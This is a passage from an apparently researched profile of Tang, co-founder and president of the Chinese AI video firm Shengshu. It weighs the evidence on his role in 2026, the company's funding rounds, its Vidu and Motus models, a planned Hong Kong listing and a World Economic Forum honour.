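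Research was probably the smallest loss, since Zhu and Bao already led the scientific work. Products and sales mattered more, because whoever runs them decides the price of a clip, which customers to pursue and which features to build first. They were also the part of the business closest to Tang's background as a product manager.

Shengshu said Luo would bring experience in commercialization and industry connections as AI video headed for a wider market. It wanted to sell Vidu to more customers in film, animation, advertising and games. This is consistent with the slow sales during Tang's time as chief executive, but the company did not publicly blame him for them. It is not known who proposed the change. Tang may have asked for it, or the investors may have pressed for it. Tang remained in charge of finance, which is slight evidence that his colleagues had not lost confidence in him, because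 a company would be unlikely to leave its money with someone it wanted to push out.

### Tang's post in 2026

Tang was probably still president in mid-2026, but there is no firm evidence for the end of the year. The latest evidence is *ShengShu Technology*, an undated entry in NeuronFeed's directory of AI companies, which lists him as co-founder and president. The entry includes a funding round from April 2026 but not a larger one from July, so it most likely dates from between the two.

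A directory entry is weak evidence, since its compiler may copy an old biography without checking it. This one also gives inconsistent figures for the company's total funding, $290 million in one place and about $380 million in another, and even the larger sum roughly equals the two rounds of early 2026 alone. Another directory entry, BriefGlance's *ShengShu Technology*, describes the company as led by Luo and Zhu.

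News articles from the summer of 2026 give little indication of whether Tang is still in his post. Liu gives short biographies of Zhu and Luo and leaves Tang out, but articles about funding rounds often name only the chief executive and the best-known scientist. There is no report that Tang has left or been replaced.

Luo and Zhu have also spoken publicly for the company. When Shengshu launched Vidu Q2 in October 2025, *ShengShu Launches New Generative AI Video Model to Rival OpenAI's Sora* (zhangxinyue, 2025) quoted Luo as saying the aim was "teaching AI to perform and express emotion." Zhu explained the company's plans when it raised money in April and July 2026. No public statement by Tang as president has been found, though he may have spoken at Chinese industry events that drew little coverage, particularly as branding was one of his duties. In 2024, by contrast, it was Tang who told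 reporters how soon Vidu would catch up with Sora.

In July 2026 Zhu presented Vidu S1, a model for live video calls with AI characters, at a forum of the Global Digital Economy Conference. According to the finance site JRJ (2026), users can build a character from a picture of a real person, an anime figure or a pet, give it a voice and direct it by speaking. Calls can go on indefinitely, with video at 960 × 540 pixels and 25 frames per second. Tang's former employer RealAI detects artificial faces on video calls, while Shengshu now makes them for legitimate use. Since Tang has worked at both companies, it is fair to ask him how Shengshu stops customers from copying someone without permission.

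### Growth, funding and a planned listing

Shengshu's users and revenue both reportedly grew more than tenfold in 2025. This growth is hard to interpret without a starting figure, since a very small business can grow tenfold and still be small. Luo's contribution is also hard to judge, because Tang was chief executive for the first ten weeks of the year, the faster, cheaper Vidu 2.0 came out in January, and the market was growing quickly.

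The product kept improving under Luo. Vidu Q3, released in January 2026, makes clips of up to 16 seconds, the same length as in the first demonstration in 2024, but adds synchronized sound, dialogue in several languages and cuts between shots. Zhong writes that it ranked second at release on the video leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

Investors then put in far more money than the company had raised at its start:

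- In February 2026 it raised over 600 million yuan in an A+ round led by 星连资本 (Xinglian Capital).
- In April it raised nearly 2 billion yuan in a B round led by Alibaba Cloud. Dou (2026), in *Chinese AI Startup ShengShu Bags USD293 Million in Alibaba Cloud-Led Fundraiser*, lists a state internet investment fund and the education company TAL among the other investors.
- In July it raised $500 million, or about 3.4 billion yuan, in a B+ round.

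These total nearly 6 billion yuan, about sixty times the angel round of 2023. According to Zhong, the company was worth more than $2 billion after the April round, compared with the $100 million reported in 2023. At that valuation, the April investors received less than 15% of the company for their $293 million.

If Tang kept the duties he received in March 2025, all this fell within his department. Raising $500 million takes months of work on accounts, forecasts and contracts, which a finance chief usually oversees. It could well be the most important work of his career. But none of the reports credits him with any part of it, and Luo may have led the talks, since a chief executive also spends much of a funding round with investors.

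Tang was also responsible for strategy, and the company changed direction. It now describes itself as a maker of general world models, which predict how their surroundings will change, including in response to a machine's actions. In December 2025, it and Tsinghua University released Motus, a model intended to serve as a robot's brain. Liu says Motus builds on UniDiffuser, a framework that Zhu's team published in March 2023, the month Shengshu began.

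An ordinary diffusion model adds noise only to the thing it will generate. UniDiffuser adds noise to two things at once, in separate amounts. For a robot, these could be the video $v$ that its camera is about to record and the movements $a$ that it is about to make. A single network

$$\epsilon_\theta(v_s,\,a_t,\,s,\,t)$$

predicts the noise in both, where the step numbers $s$ and $t$ show how noisy each one is and 0 means no noise at all. Suppose the robot has to pick up a cup. If $t = 0$, the movements are fixed and the network predicts what the camera will see, such as the cup rising or tipping over. If $s = 0$, the video is fixed and the network works out which movements would produce it. If both start as pure noise, it generates a plan and its result together. A company that has already trained a good video model therefore has a head start, because much of what the robot needs to know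 about falling cups is in the videos.

Zhu argued in July 2026 that a large and varied collection of data centred on video was the most practical route to a general world model. Dou reports that Shengshu was already working with several robotics companies. It is unknown whether Tang helped choose this direction. The idea comes from Zhu's research, and it is Zhu and Luo who have explained it.

On 30 March 2026 Shengshu became a joint-stock company, a legal form that divides ownership into equal shares. A mainland company must take this form before it can list its shares on an exchange. The change could affect Tang, because Chinese law bars directors and senior managers of such a company from selling their shares in the first year after a listing and limits their sales after that for as long as they stay in office. The size of Tang's stake, if he has one, is not public.

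The listing is still only a plan. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Shengshu was considering selling shares in Hong Kong, possibly in 2027, to raise more than $500 million. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *新股IPO丨AI視頻平台生數科技據悉考慮來港上市 阿里持股* (2026) ("AI video platform Shengshu said to consider Hong Kong listing; Alibaba holds shares") relays the report and adds that the company and its two banks, CICC and CITIC Securities, declined to comment. JRJ's article gives the same details in much the same words, so it is not independent confirmation.

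Shengshu's competitors give it reasons to hurry. According to Zhong, Aishi, the maker of PixVerse, may list in Hong Kong as early as 2026, and Kuaishou's Kling has raised $2.8 billion from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. That is more than three times what Shengshu raised in its three rounds, and some of it came from the group that led Shengshu's April round.

A Hong Kong listing would clear up much of what is uncertain about Tang, because the prospectus has to name the directors and senior managers and describe their careers. If Tang is still one of them, the prospectus should give his present duties and the dates of his earlier jobs.

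### Founder or co-founder

Coverage has identified Tang as a founder less often since he stopped being chief executive. When he changed posts, zhangxinyue called him a co-founder, as Shengshu had done the year before. Most coverage from 2026 names only Zhu as a founder. JRJ and Liu both call Zhu the founder, and Dou writes that Zhu "set up the company in 2023." Dou's article appeared on Yicai, which in 2023 had instead credited the three companies that incubated Shengshu.

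Nearly all the published accounts are compatible if Zhu is the founder (创始人) and Tang and Bao are co-founders (联合创始人). Chinese startups often have one founder and several co-founders of lower standing. The older Yicai report is the hardest to reconcile, but it may describe another side of the same event, in which the three companies provided the backing, Zhu's group provided the technology, and Tang ran the business from the start.

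The shift in emphasis also suits the company's current pitch to investors, a world model for robots. Its success depends on research, and Zhu is the researcher. In 2023 and 2024, when reporters asked about funding and release dates, Tang was the natural person to name.

### Honours

Tang has no confirmed award in his own name from his years at RealAI or Shengshu. His known personal honours are the student and early-career ones listed on his web page, such as the 2013 Siebel scholarship.

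The most prominent honour during Tang's time as president went to the company. In June 2025 Shengshu announced that the World Economic Forum had named it a Technology Pioneer. The announcement, carried by Quamnet (2025), quoted Luo. Shengshu said it was chosen for being the first to develop and commercialize "native multi-modal large models" built to generate high-definition video in seconds. This claim to be first is narrow, because PixVerse was available to the public months before Vidu.

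The Forum's own pages give only indirect support. The World Economic Forum (2025) explains in an article on the 2025 cohort that members contribute to its projects for two years, and refers readers to a separate list for the full membership. The Forum's profile of the company, *Shengshu Technology*, doesn't mention the award and looks out of date. It describes the company as turning text into "graphs", apparently a mistranslation of the Chinese word for pictures, and the tasks it lists are those of UniDiffuser in 2023. Shengshu's announcement is therefore the only direct evidence for the award, but there is little reason to doubt it, since anyone could check it against the Forum's list.

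Tang has some share in the achievement. Vidu had existed for about fourteen months when the company announced the award, and he was chief executive for the first eleven.
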